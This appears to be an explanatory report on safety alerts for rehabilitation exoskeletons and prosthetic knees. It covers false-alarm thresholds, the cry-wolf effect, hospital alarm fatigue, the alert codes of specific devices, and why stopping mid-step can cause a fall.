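Children who cannot read need pictures. Pictures work better for simple, concrete ideas, such as a foot slipping in a puddle, than for abstract ones. The US standard requires at least 85% of the people tested to understand a safety symbol, while the international standard requires 67%. Both figures refer to the general public, so a symbol could pass and still confuse most six-year-olds.

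A warning meant to protect a child also often depends on an adult. A parent who reads and understands the label still has to get the child to stay off the wet floor. This adds another stage at which the warning can fail, and it fails completely if the child is alone.

Older people need print they can read with weaker eyesight. Wogalter and colleagues also advise keeping warnings for them as brief and direct as possible, because short-term memory declines with age. Brevity conflicts somewhat with the advice to state the hazard, the consequences and the remedy. One solution would be to give the full explanation in training and put only the essential instruction, such as "Wet floor: stop", on the device.

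Pictures can't simply replace words in warnings for older people. Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which older people had some difficulty connecting symbols with their meanings and focused on different parts of the picture than younger people did.

Wogalter and colleagues do not discuss people with cognitive impairment, although a stroke can damage memory and attention as well as movement. Their advice for older people seems a reasonable place to start. A patient who forgets instructions may also depend more on a reminder at the wet floor and on a companion who knows the rule. Because a patient may repeat a warning word for word and still step onto the wet tiles, designers would need to watch what such patients do in a safe setting.

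## How many false alarms can a warning system afford?

A printed label gives the same warning on every floor, but an exoskeleton with suitable sensors could give an alert only when the next step looks dangerous. Its sensors will sometimes be wrong, so designers have to decide how strong the signs of danger must be to trigger an alert. If the system reacts to every small wobble, most alerts will be false alarms and people may stop responding, but if it reacts only to obvious danger, some falls will happen without warning.

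A less sensitive detector can prevent more accidents than one that misses fewer hazards, if people respond to more of its alerts. This matters less when people have time to check an alert themselves.

### Setting the threshold

A detector combines its sensor readings into a score, such as one for how unsteady a step looks, and gives an alert when the score passes a threshold. Some safe steps look unsteady and some dangerous ones look normal, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous steps but causes more false alarms. Reducing both missed dangers and false alarms takes better sensors or better analysis of their readings.

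Designers usually choose a low threshold, so that the system gives an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal and misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. It is appealing because a missed hazard can injure someone, while a false alarm usually only annoys them.

### Why most alerts can be false

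The positive predictive value (PPV) of a detector is the share of its alerts that are true. It depends on the share of steps that are dangerous (p), the share of dangerous steps that the detector catches (s) and the share of safe steps that set off a false alarm (f):

PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The fraction is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. The table compares two invented detectors over 100,000 steps, assuming that one step in 1,000 is dangerous, or 100 in total. The detectors could be nearly the same sensor, one with a low threshold and the other with a high one.

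| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous steps caught (s) | 95% | 80% |
| Share of safe steps that set off an alert (f) | 1% | 0.05% |
| True alerts | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 999 | 50 |
| Missed dangerous steps | 5 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are true (PPV) | 9% | 62% |

The sensitive detector falsely flags only 1% of safe steps, but safe steps are so common that its false alarms outnumber its true alerts by more than ten to one.

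The PPV also depends on the surroundings. On icy ground where one step in 50 is dangerous, about 66% of the sensitive detector's alerts would be true. A patient who trains on a difficult course could learn that the alerts are usually right, then go home and find that they are nearly always wrong.

### What the costs recommend

Decision theory offers a simple rule for setting the threshold. If the probability of danger is q, staying silent has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss. Giving an alert has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. The alert is worth giving when silence would cost more, which happens when:

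q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a fall is 500 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the exoskeleton should give an alert even when about 499 of every 500 such alerts would be false.

By this reasoning, the sensitive detector is much better. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a fall does 500. If wearers obeyed every alert and so avoided the falls it warned of, total harm over the 100,000 steps would be about 3,500 units with the sensitive detector and about 10,000 with the strict one.

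But the rule treats each alert as a separate decision, even though a false alarm can make people less likely to respond to the next one. Suppose the share of alerts that wearers respond to equals the share that are true. With the sensitive detector, they would respond to 9% of alerts, and since it catches 95% of dangerous steps, they would avoid about 8% of falls. With the strict detector, they would respond to 62% of alerts and avoid about 49% of falls. The losses would be about 47,000 units with the sensitive detector and 25,000 with the strict one, so the strict detector would now be the better choice.

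This reversal depends on how far people's response rate drops. In this example, the sensitive detector would prevent more falls than the strict one if wearers responded to more than 52% of its alerts.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms may respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or none.

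People who use probability matching are right less often than they could be. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches that rate by responding to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time.

Yet people match probabilities even when they have money at stake and there is no pattern to find, according to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016). Many of them rated the all-or-none strategy as better once it was described to them. A therapist might therefore persuade a wearer to stop at every alert by explaining why, but experiments would have to test whether the wearer kept stopping after weeks of false alarms.

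Matching was less common in a later experiment. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system flagged containers of faulty product while the students did arithmetic for another task. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The researchers set these rates by varying the share of faulty containers from about 5% to 82%, and kept the detector the same. The students first learned from practice how reliable the alarms were, then saw the exact figures.

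By the end, students responded to about 16% of alarms in the group where 10% were true, and to nearly all alarms where at least 70% were true. These averages look as if students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, but individual students used different strategies. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Another 16 responded to some, typically a somewhat larger share than were true, and three responded to all.

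If exoskeleton wearers responded to 16% of the sensitive detector's alerts, they would avoid about 15% of falls, which is more than matching would achieve but far less than the strict detector's 49%.

Wearers might respond more often than the students did, because a fall is much worse than losing points. The students lost as many points for missing a faulty container as for reworking a good one, so ignoring alarms that were usually false gave them the best score and left more time for arithmetic. Weighing the harm of a fall against the trouble of responding, a wearer should obey an alert with a 9% chance of being true, but she may not reason that way after ten false alerts in a row.

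### When people can check

Manzey and colleagues then gave another 80 students the chance to check each alarm against accurate data. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Students whose alarms were true 90% of the time made the right decision less often, in 87% of cases, because they often responded without checking.

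Checking took time away from the students' other work. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, students completed about 61 arithmetic tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and still only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Behaviour did change in a fourth experiment, when students had an additional task. Manzey and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload worsened the cry-wolf effect. Walking in an exoskeleton already takes concentration, so a wearer may have little attention left for checking.

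*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) works out when to check an alert by comparing the expected value of obeying it, ignoring it and checking it first. In one example, all correct decisions are equally valuable, all errors are equally bad, and the loss from a check is half the loss from an error. The best strategy is to obey alerts that are more than 75% likely to be true, ignore those below 25% and check the rest.

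The range is much wider for an exoskeleton. Suppose a fall is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, and a glance at the floor is a fifth as bad as a needless stop. Checking is then the best response to any alert with a probability between 0.04% and 80% of being true, which covers both invented detectors. This assumes that a glance reveals the danger in time. A glance could reveal a puddle, but perhaps not a failing motor.

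### Trusting the silence

A detector also affects people when it gives no alert. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance with alerts from reliance, which here means only carrying on as normal while the system is silent. In his analysis, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

An exoskeleton wearer who relies on silence in this way may stop watching the floor. That would be riskier with the strict detector, which misses 20 dangerous steps in 100,000, than with the sensitive one, which misses 5. She would struggle to notice the difference from experience, because even the strict detector misses only about one dangerous step for every 5,000 silent ones. A detector with few false alarms could therefore encourage overtrust in its silence and leave the wearer less prepared for the hazards it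 misses.

Manzey and colleagues' results support Meyer's distinction. In their first experiment, false alarms did not make students less willing to leave a container alone when the alarm was silent. But they cite other experiments in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

People may react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which compliance with alarms without checking fell by about 25% when the share of alarms that were true dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on the system's silence fell by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98% to 93%.

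### How reliable is reliable enough?

Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share people obeyed without checking rose by about seven points. They switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly obeying them when about 70% were true. Only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms, so this figure is rough.

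According to a well-known estimate from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time does more harm than good. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid below this level of reliability, even if they would do better to ignore it.

The estimate is for an aid's overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well a detector of rare hazards works. The sensitive exoskeleton detector classifies about 99% of steps correctly, but 91% of its alerts are false. A detector that never gave an alert would be correct for about 99.9% of steps but would not prevent any falls.

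For an exoskeleton, it makes more sense to aim for 70% of alerts to be true, the level at which most of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study obeyed nearly every alarm. The strict detector gives a false alarm on one safe step in 2,000. To reach 70% without missing more hazards, it would have to lower that rate to about one in 2,900.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors give far more false alarms than that. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text, but about 380,000 made a sound, which was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

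Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast, potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites even higher counts, with an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and 771 in one of its intensive care units. According to *Veritas-RPM* (2026), between 74% and 99% of alerts from current remote monitoring systems, which track patients at home, are false.

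Staff can become so used to alarms that they respond slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death received wide publicity in 2010. The monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. US federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

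Alarm fatigue may come from both habituation to a repeated sound and a reasonable belief that the alarm is probably false. Changing the sound might reduce habituation but would not make the alarms more believable.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that good evidence is lacking on how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes, and that researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue. The hospital counts therefore show that staff face a very large number of false alarms, but they do not measure how many true alarms staff miss as a result.

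### Where false alarms did no obvious harm

Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts, but one study found no cry-wolf effect among them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not come too close together more often.

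Unlike the students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the controllers could see the aircraft on radar, and they often acted before the alert came. An exoskeleton wearer who feels herself tipping may also react before an alert, but someone with a spinal cord injury may have too little feeling in her legs to do so.

The study covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a small effect. In addition, more than half of the alerts were true, a much higher share than in the intensive care units or for the sensitive exoskeleton detector. The study therefore offers little reassurance about a system in which 90% of alerts are false.

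Some air traffic systems perform worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were a nuisance at US centres handling aircraft between airports. They based this partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so some of these alerts may have been accurate but unnecessary. In an extreme case in West Africa, described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false.

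Research on driving is also mixed. In an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. The paper cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms seemed to help, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

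### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely a hazard is, for example with a yellow light for possible danger and a red one for probable danger. In Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, people trusted graded alerts more than a simple alarm and complied with their alarms more often. They also did better at responding to alerts and at their other task. They performed best when they had graded alerts and could also check them.

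A later experiment from the same university, *Do we really need more stages?*, is less favourable to graded alerts. Sixty students ran a version of the simulated plant in which they could not check alarms. The table shows the four systems the experiment compared.

| System | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|
| Single alarm, low threshold | 43% |
| Single alarm, high threshold | 69% |
| Two levels | Yellow 29%, red 88% |
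| Three levels | Yellow 18%, amber 50%, red 88% |

The students who used the single alarm with a high threshold missed the fewest faulty containers. Their alarm missed more than the other systems did, but they made up for this by responding to nearly every alarm. The exoskeleton calculation predicts the same pattern, though dangerous steps would be much rarer than faulty containers, which were 30% of the total.

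The two-level system did not perform significantly better than the single alarm with a low threshold. The three-level system helped students tell faulty containers from good ones, but many used it much like a single alarm with a high threshold. Ten of the 14 students analysed in that group ignored most yellow alerts, and half treated amber like red.

If the two invented detectors were the same sensor with two thresholds, an exoskeleton could combine them, giving a strong alert above the high threshold and a mild one between the two. Over 100,000 steps, it would give 964 mild alerts, of which only 15 (1.6%) would be true. A wearer who responded to just 1.6% of the mild alerts would avoid almost no additional falls. Mild alerts could still be useful if they prompted her to glance at the floor, but nearly a thousand interruptions might make her pay less attention to the strong alerts.

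### Reducing false alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms without replacing their monitors. Drew and colleagues recommend adjusting alarm settings to each patient and adding delays to some alarms so that brief changes do not set them off. They also suggest that monitors use all available heart signals, because a weak signal from one electrode can cause a false alarm. An exoskeleton could also adjust its threshold to the wearer's usual gait, but a long delay would make an alert useless to someone about to fall.

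Software can also filter out false alerts. In simulated cases, the AI system described in *Veritas-RPM* dismissed 83.7% of false alerts from home monitoring. For the sensitive exoskeleton detector, a filter that dismissed the same share of false alerts and no true ones would raise the proportion of alerts that are true from 9% to 37%. Keeping the true alerts is essential, because a filter that dismissed every alert would remove all false alarms but offer no protection.

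Evidence from working hospitals is limited. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications, only eight of which reported original work. The measures studied included changing alarm settings, training staff and introducing quiet hours. Their benefits varied, and it was unclear whether the benefits lasted or whether combining measures worked better than using one.

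Two recent studies tested ways to change how nurses manage alarms. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two Israeli units before and after nurses gained authority over alarm thresholds, which most Israeli hospitals had reserved for doctors. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, compared 62 nurses who received a reminder about managing alarms with 53 who did not. Neither study assigned participants at random, so other differences between the groups or periods could have affected the results.

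Raising alarm thresholds can silence true alarms as well as false ones, so a quieter unit is not necessarily safer. Ong and colleagues found little direct evidence on how these measures affect patient monitoring, and recommend that future studies assess patient safety as well as noise.

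## How should a rehabilitation robot warn its user?

Even an alert that is nearly always correct fails if the wearer cannot feel it, does not know what it means or has no time to act on it. An exoskeleton can alert its wearer to slow hazards, such as a low battery that may leave 15 minutes to act, but it has to respond by itself to fast ones, such as a stumble that may leave less than a second. Designers need to choose that response carefully, because stopping in mid-step can cause a fall.

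### What the ReWalk does when something goes wrong

When the FDA allowed the ReWalk onto the US market in June 2014, it created a new category of medical device for powered exoskeletons. The agency's review (copy hosted by Innolitics) describes how the ReWalk responds to nine problems.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Fault found at start-up | Does not run until someone corrects the fault |
| Wearer selects an unsuitable mode, such as walking while seated | Does not enter that mode |
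| Joint bends too far | Software limits and mechanical stops hold it |
| Wearer loses balance while rising | Returns to sitting |
| Leg meets an obstacle | Buzzer and vibration, and the leg returns to standing |
| Battery is low | Short vibration every 10 seconds |
| Main computer fails | Switches to manual buttons, which can move the legs into a sitting position |
| Wrist controller loses contact | Buttons on the hip take over |
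| Power fails completely | Sinks slowly into a sitting position |

The review mentions a sound or vibration for only two of the nine cases, an obstacle and a low battery. For the other seven, the wearer depends on what the machine does.

The battery alert starts when about 15 minutes of power remain. A wearer who keeps walking would feel some 90 vibrations before the power ran out, and she might well stop noticing them. In a pilot study that the FDA reviewed, participants walked between 10 and 79 metres in six minutes. At those speeds, the slowest would cover about 25 metres in 15 minutes and the fastest nearly 200, so an alert that gives some wearers enough time could come too late for others.

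The obstacle alert works differently. The wearer starts each step by tilting forward, and a motor swings the leg. If the foot catches on something, the motor has to work harder. Once its effort passes a set limit, the ReWalk gives the alert and moves the leg back. This is too late to help her avoid the obstacle, but the alert tells her why the leg has stopped, which she may not know if she has no feeling in her foot.

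Returning to sitting is a good response when a wearer tips while getting up, because the chair is still behind her. The ReWalk had no equivalent response for a fall while walking. A comparison in a 2016 FDA clearance lists its fall detection as "None".

If the power fails completely, the wearer's weight turns the motors, and magnetic resistance inside them slows her descent. The maker calls this a "graceful collapse". According to the 2016 comparison, it happens "whether user is in safe condition for sitting or not". In the later ReWalk 6.0, a flat battery also causes this collapse, which can lower the wearer to the ground, according to a clearance hosted by Innolitics (2020). The low-battery alert therefore also warns her that she may soon collapse.

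ReWalk's letter *Reminder on thigh strap position and tightness, sit to stand technique* (2017) told owners and their companions to be prepared for a graceful collapse and to get out of the exoskeleton afterward.

The maker also relied on instructions to deal with a fault that appeared in endurance tests. Two exoskeletons each sat down and stood up 73,000 times without structural failure, but they sometimes became "stuck". The FDA accepted this because the labelling explained how to recover. The wearer or a companion would have to remember that explanation when the device got stuck.

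The 2014 model's vibrator was sensibly placed in a backpack. The FDA had cleared the device for home use by people with spinal injuries from T7 down to L5. A person with a complete injury at T7 usually has no feeling below about the lower end of the breastbone, so they could feel a vibration between the shoulder blades but not at the hips or legs.

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, reported that the ReWalk 6.0 moved the computer and battery from the backpack to the back of the pelvis for comfort. If the vibrator moved with them, many wearers might not feel it unless the frame or straps carried the vibration higher up the body.

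### Could a user remember the codes?

The more problems a device can signal, the more its user has to remember. The Power Knee, a motorised artificial knee for people who have lost a leg at or above the knee, warns its user with beeps, vibrations and a flashing light. Össur's *Instructions for Use Power Knee* lists eight problems, which share four patterns of sound and vibration.

| Signal | Possible causes | What happens next |
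|---|---|---|
| Two beeps, and a half-second vibration at the next step | Battery at 15%, or motor hot | Knee works normally |
| Ten beeps every 7.5 seconds, and three vibrations every 10 seconds | Battery at 10%, motor critically hot, or either of two kinds of sensor error | Knee shuts down after 60 seconds |
| One beep and two vibrations | Motor hot while the knee is locked in a bent position | Knee unlocks and begins to yield under load |
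| Three falling tones | Critical battery error | Knee shuts down at once |

The user also hears the falling tones whenever she switches the knee off herself, so she may have heard them hundreds of times as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Ottobock's hydraulic knee, the Kenevo, vibrates in a different pattern for each problem, according to its manual, reproduced by ManualsLib. Three long vibrations mean that the battery is below 35%, five that it is below 20%, and ten that it is below 15% and the knee will soon switch off. Other patterns indicate overheating or a severe error. This code gives more information than the Power Knee's, but the user has to count vibrations while walking.

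The codes also conflict between devices. Three vibrations from a Kenevo mean that the battery needs charging soon, but three vibrations from a Power Knee, repeated and accompanied by beeps, mean that the leg will stop working within a minute. Someone who switched from a Kenevo to a Power Knee could dangerously mistake the second warning for the first.

Flashing lights also mean different things on different devices. A flashing green light on the Power Knee's battery means the battery is charging normally. According to the FDA, ReWalk's maker told users after the battery fires to stop charging if the charger's lights flashed.

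Most users probably could not recall a full set of codes months after learning them. Someone who charges her leg every night may hardly ever hear an alert and so get little practice. Össur's *Power Knee Fitting Guidelines* include a review of the signals and practice in walking without power. In its *Rheo Knee* instructions, Össur also asks clinicians to ensure that patients recognise the signals for power loss. A clinic could find out how much users retain by playing them the signals at a check-up and asking what they would do.

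A better code would depend on what the user has to do and how soon, not on what has gone wrong. The Power Knee partly works this way. Its most urgent repeating signal has four possible causes, but all of them lead to the same shutdown, so the user needs to get to a chair or a handrail in every case. She can look up the cause later in the phone app.

The written instructions are less helpful. They tell the user to "immediately stop walking and proceed with caution" after any signal, which is excessive when the battery is at 15%. A full charge lasts between 4 and 20 hours, so if the battery drains evenly, she has between 12 minutes and an hour before it reaches 10%. If she stops each time and nothing happens, she may learn to keep walking, even when she has only 60 seconds left.

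### What newer exoskeletons changed

Other exoskeletons give different signals and behave differently when they lose power. The table compares the first ReWalk with two competitors, using the FDA's 2016 comparison and a 2017 FDA clearance for the Indego.

| Exoskeleton | Signals | Response to a fall while walking | If the power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWalk (2014) | Vibration, buzzer, lights on the wrist controller | None | Sinks slowly |
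| Ekso GT (2016) | Sound, display on a handheld controller | None | Knees lock, hips move freely |
| Indego (2017) | Vibration, lights on the hip unit | Repositions the wearer during the fall | Knees lock, hips move freely |

The Indego detects a forward, backward or sideways fall as it happens and moves the wearer into a position meant to reduce injury. She doesn't have to notice anything for this to happen. The clearance describes the feature, but the description alone doesn't show how many injuries it prevents.

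Later devices kept many of these features. The Phoenix signals its wearer with sounds and lights, and its knees lock if the power fails, according to Innolitics (2019). The EksoNR's knees also lock, but Innolitics (2020) describes its signals as feedback for the therapist, who controls the device in a clinic.

The ReWalk 7 has a new battery, a smartwatch controller and an optional set of buttons on one crutch. The changes listed in its clearance, hosted by Innolitics (2025), do not include a new alert, but they may make alerts easier to obey. The crutch buttons let a wearer change modes without letting go of the crutch and, according to Lifeward's *Seventh generation of industry-leading personal exoskeleton is now available nationwide* (2025), stop the same way. The therapist also has a new control for stopping the device.

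The smartwatch could deliver vibrating warnings where users can feel them. Most people with an injury at T7 or below have normal feeling in their wrists, and many smartwatches can vibrate. Lifeward says the watch can select modes, set goals and track use, so alerts would be an obvious addition if it does not already give them.

### Which sense to use

The choice between sound, light and vibration, on which parents and clinicians disagreed, should depend first on what the wearer can perceive.

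Vibration works in a noisy room and doesn't embarrass the wearer, but it has to reach skin that has feeling. A person with an artificial leg can usually feel the leg vibrate through the socket, but someone with a complete spinal cord injury can't feel a leg brace vibrate. A stroke patient may have lost feeling on one side, so the vibration should be on the other.

The Power Knee delays its milder vibration until the user next puts weight on the leg. The vibration may be easier to feel then, since the socket is pressing against the limb. Her foot is also on the ground, so the vibration is less likely to startle her in mid-step.

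Sound reaches the wearer and anyone near her, although she may miss it in traffic or if she has hearing loss. Speech can tell her what to do without her having to learn a code, but a stroke can make language hard to understand. For such a patient, one distinctive tone that always means "stand still" might work better than a sentence.

Lights and displays are a poor choice for urgent warnings. To see the original wrist display of the ReWalk exoskeleton, a wearer had to look away from where she was going while both hands were on her crutches. A stroke can also leave a patient unaware of things on one side, including a warning light. A display is more useful for details the user can check once seated.

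Experiments with spoken and written warnings suggest that it is safer to warn users through two senses than one. The 2014 ReWalk used both sound and vibration for obstacles, but only a vibration was described for the battery. At the fitting, a therapist could trigger each signal while the patient walks and ask what she noticed. This would be better than inferring what she can feel from her diagnosis, because feeling varies between people with the same level of injury.

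### Whom to alert

An alert should go to whoever can act in time. For a low battery, that is usually the wearer, because she decides where to walk. But her companion may have to fetch a wheelchair, so he or she should know too. A vibration in a backpack alerts only the wearer. The Indego's lights and vibration are meant to alert both people, but the companion will miss the lights if looking elsewhere.

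A companion can help in a fall only from within arm's reach, and may get hurt. The FDA's 2014 review of the ReWalk warned that the device could injure a companion who tried to steady the wearer. The device weighed about 30 kilograms and its wearer could weigh up to 100, so the companion might have to hold up to about 130 kilograms. An alert that only makes the companion rush forward could endanger them both.

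The companion therefore needs to have practised a particular action. ReWalk's 2017 letter describes one for standing up. If the wearer needs help, the companion holds the pelvic band with one hand and supports her under the sitting bone with the other, so that her body rises with the frame instead of slipping down. To be certified by the maker, companions also had to show that they understood the ReWalk's alerts.

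The parents in the 2017 survey liked text message alerts best, but a parent who receives a text is too far away to stop a fall. Texts could still be useful for reporting that nobody has charged the battery or that someone has switched on the exoskeleton without an adult present. When a child is already walking, the exoskeleton should use a sound to warn the adult beside her.

Therapists can also look for patterns in alerts. If the device keeps signalling obstacles on a clear floor, the wearer may be dragging her foot, or the device may be set too sensitively. The ReWalk's software lets a therapist lower the force at which the leg stops a step and returns to standing. The therapist would learn more from a weekly count of these events than from a message each time.

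### How much time an alert leaves

The time available determines what the wearer can do in response to an alert. The first three rows below come from the devices' documents, and the others are estimates.

| Situation | Time left | Useful action |
|---|---|---|
| ReWalk battery low | About 15 minutes | Go to the nearest suitable chair |
| Power Knee about to shut down | 60 seconds | Reach a seat or something to hold |
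| ReWalk about to rise or sit | 3 seconds | Get the crutches and body ready |
| Wet floor 2 metres ahead | About 3 seconds | Stop before reaching it |
| Fall has begun | Less than 1 second | Usually none |
| Sudden loss of power | None | None |

The ReWalk is designed to wait three seconds before it rises or sits. The wearer has requested the movement herself, so she expects it and knows how to prepare. This is much easier than responding to a surprise.

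The figure for the wet floor assumes she is walking at the ReWalk 6.0's top speed of 2.3 kilometres an hour and that the exoskeleton can detect water. Three seconds should be enough if she only has to stop stepping. But the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had about as long, and a wearer who expects the exoskeleton to handle a wet floor might react as late as they did.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a fall develops. Treat the wearer as a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall that pivots at the feet. If she is leaning at an angle θ₀ and nothing holds her back, her angle after t seconds is approximately:

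θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / 0.35)

The function cosh starts at 1 and rises ever more steeply. The 0.35 seconds comes from √(2L/3g), where L is the pole's height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 5 degrees becomes 10 degrees after about 0.46 seconds and 20 degrees after 0.72.

Suppose her crutches can no longer stop her fall once she reaches 20 degrees. An alert at 5 degrees would give her about 0.7 seconds, and an alert at 10 degrees only about 0.26. People need roughly 0.2 seconds to begin responding even to a simple signal they are waiting for, and she would still have to move a crutch. A real wearer would often have less time because she would already be moving.

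An alert at 5 degrees would also give very many false alarms, because ReWalk wearers lean forward to start every step. To avoid them, the detector would have to distinguish a fall from a normal step within a few tenths of a second. If it could, moving the exoskeleton's legs would do more good than warning the wearer.

Some dangers develop slowly enough for an alert, but the device may have no way to detect them. The 2014 ReWalk sensed the wearer's tilt and the effort of its motors, and neither reveals a wet floor or a rubbing strap. Skin injuries were common in the trials the FDA reviewed. In the pilot study, three of the six people who completed the walking tests had 13 skin lesions between them, and in another trial five of the seven participants had abrasions. A wearer without feeling in her legs can't feel these injuries, so somebody has to inspect her skin until exoskeletons can measure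 pressure under the straps.

Thin bones are a similar problem, because an exoskeleton that senses only movement and effort cannot detect when a heel bone is about to break. Screening patients for thin bones beforehand protects them better than any alert could.

In other cases, such as when the Atalante X exoskeleton loses its balance sideways, the main protection is a person holding the device. Wandercraft's *Urgent Field Safety Notice (FSN)* (2025) concerned centres that used the exoskeleton with a mobile patient hoist. According to the FDA, the company also promised to strengthen its training.

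### Why stopping can cause a fall

Clinicians most often chose stopping as the response for a child's exoskeleton, but stopping mid-stride could make the child fall, because a walking person depends on the next step to stay upright. Stopping sounds safe because most machines are harmless when they are still.

A person can stand still as long as her centre of mass is above the area between her feet and crutches. When she walks, her body moves forward beyond the foot she is standing on, and the other foot lands in time to catch her. If her exoskeleton freezes while that foot is in the air, her body keeps moving and only her crutches can catch her.

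How much support she needs depends on her speed. To stop without toppling, she needs a foot or crutch on the ground ahead of her centre of mass by at least:

distance = v√(h/g)

Here v is her speed and h is the height of her centre of mass. At 2.3 kilometres an hour, with her centre of mass one metre high, the distance is about 20 centimetres, and at half that speed it is about 10.

An exoskeleton that slows down before it stops is therefore less likely to tip its wearer over. Few parents or clinicians chose slowing down in the surveys, but they may not have thought of it as a way to stop. If the floor is level and there is time for another step or two, the exoskeleton should probably slow down, finish the step and stop with both feet on the ground.

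If something blocks the user's foot, the ReWalk can't finish the step, so it returns the leg to standing. She then has both feet on the ground but may be leaning forward and have to push herself back with her crutches.

A device that loses power may be unable to finish a step. If it collapses slowly, the wearer goes down with some control, which could help if she is too tired to stand but could be very dangerous on a staircase or in a road. If its knees lock, she stays upright and a companion has time to bring a chair, but her hips can still fold, so she has to support her upper body. One exoskeleton described by Innolitics locks both the knees and the pelvis, which should keep her upper body steadier but leaves her less able to adjust her balance.

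The FDA found that the Ekso's locking knees raised no new safety concerns compared with the ReWalk's collapse. It judged the Ekso acceptable but did not test which response causes fewer injuries. Locking seems better for a short interruption on level ground with a companion nearby. Neither response is reliably safe on stairs, so the low-battery alert should come before the wearer starts to climb. Ideally, the exoskeleton would not let her start without enough charge to finish.

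The ReWalk's start-up check follows the same principle. If it finds a fault while the user is still in her chair, the device does not stand. She misses a walk, but staying seated cannot make her fall.

### Gait trainers, exercise coaches and wheelchairs

Stopping is usually safer in a stationary gait trainer, because a harness commonly supports the patient and a therapist stands nearby. The treadmill and the robotic legs still have to stop together, since a belt that kept moving under locked legs would drag the patient's feet backward. Alerting the therapist is also more useful here than at home, because the therapist can reach the controls at once.

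A humanoid exercise coach that never touches its patient can stop without making her lose her balance, and it can speak to her. Deciding what it should ask her to do if she seems dizzy or unsteady is harder, because it cannot catch her. "Sit down now" is good advice only if there is a chair behind her, so it is safest to put one there before the exercises begin.

A powered wheelchair keeps its user seated, but a sudden stop can throw her forward, and stopping halfway across a road leaves her in the path of traffic. As with an exoskeleton, slowing early is better than braking late. She also needs a way to override a false alarm and keep moving out of danger. These conclusions come from how the machines work. Designers would need trials with users to choose the exact signals and braking distances.

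### Testing alerts with patients

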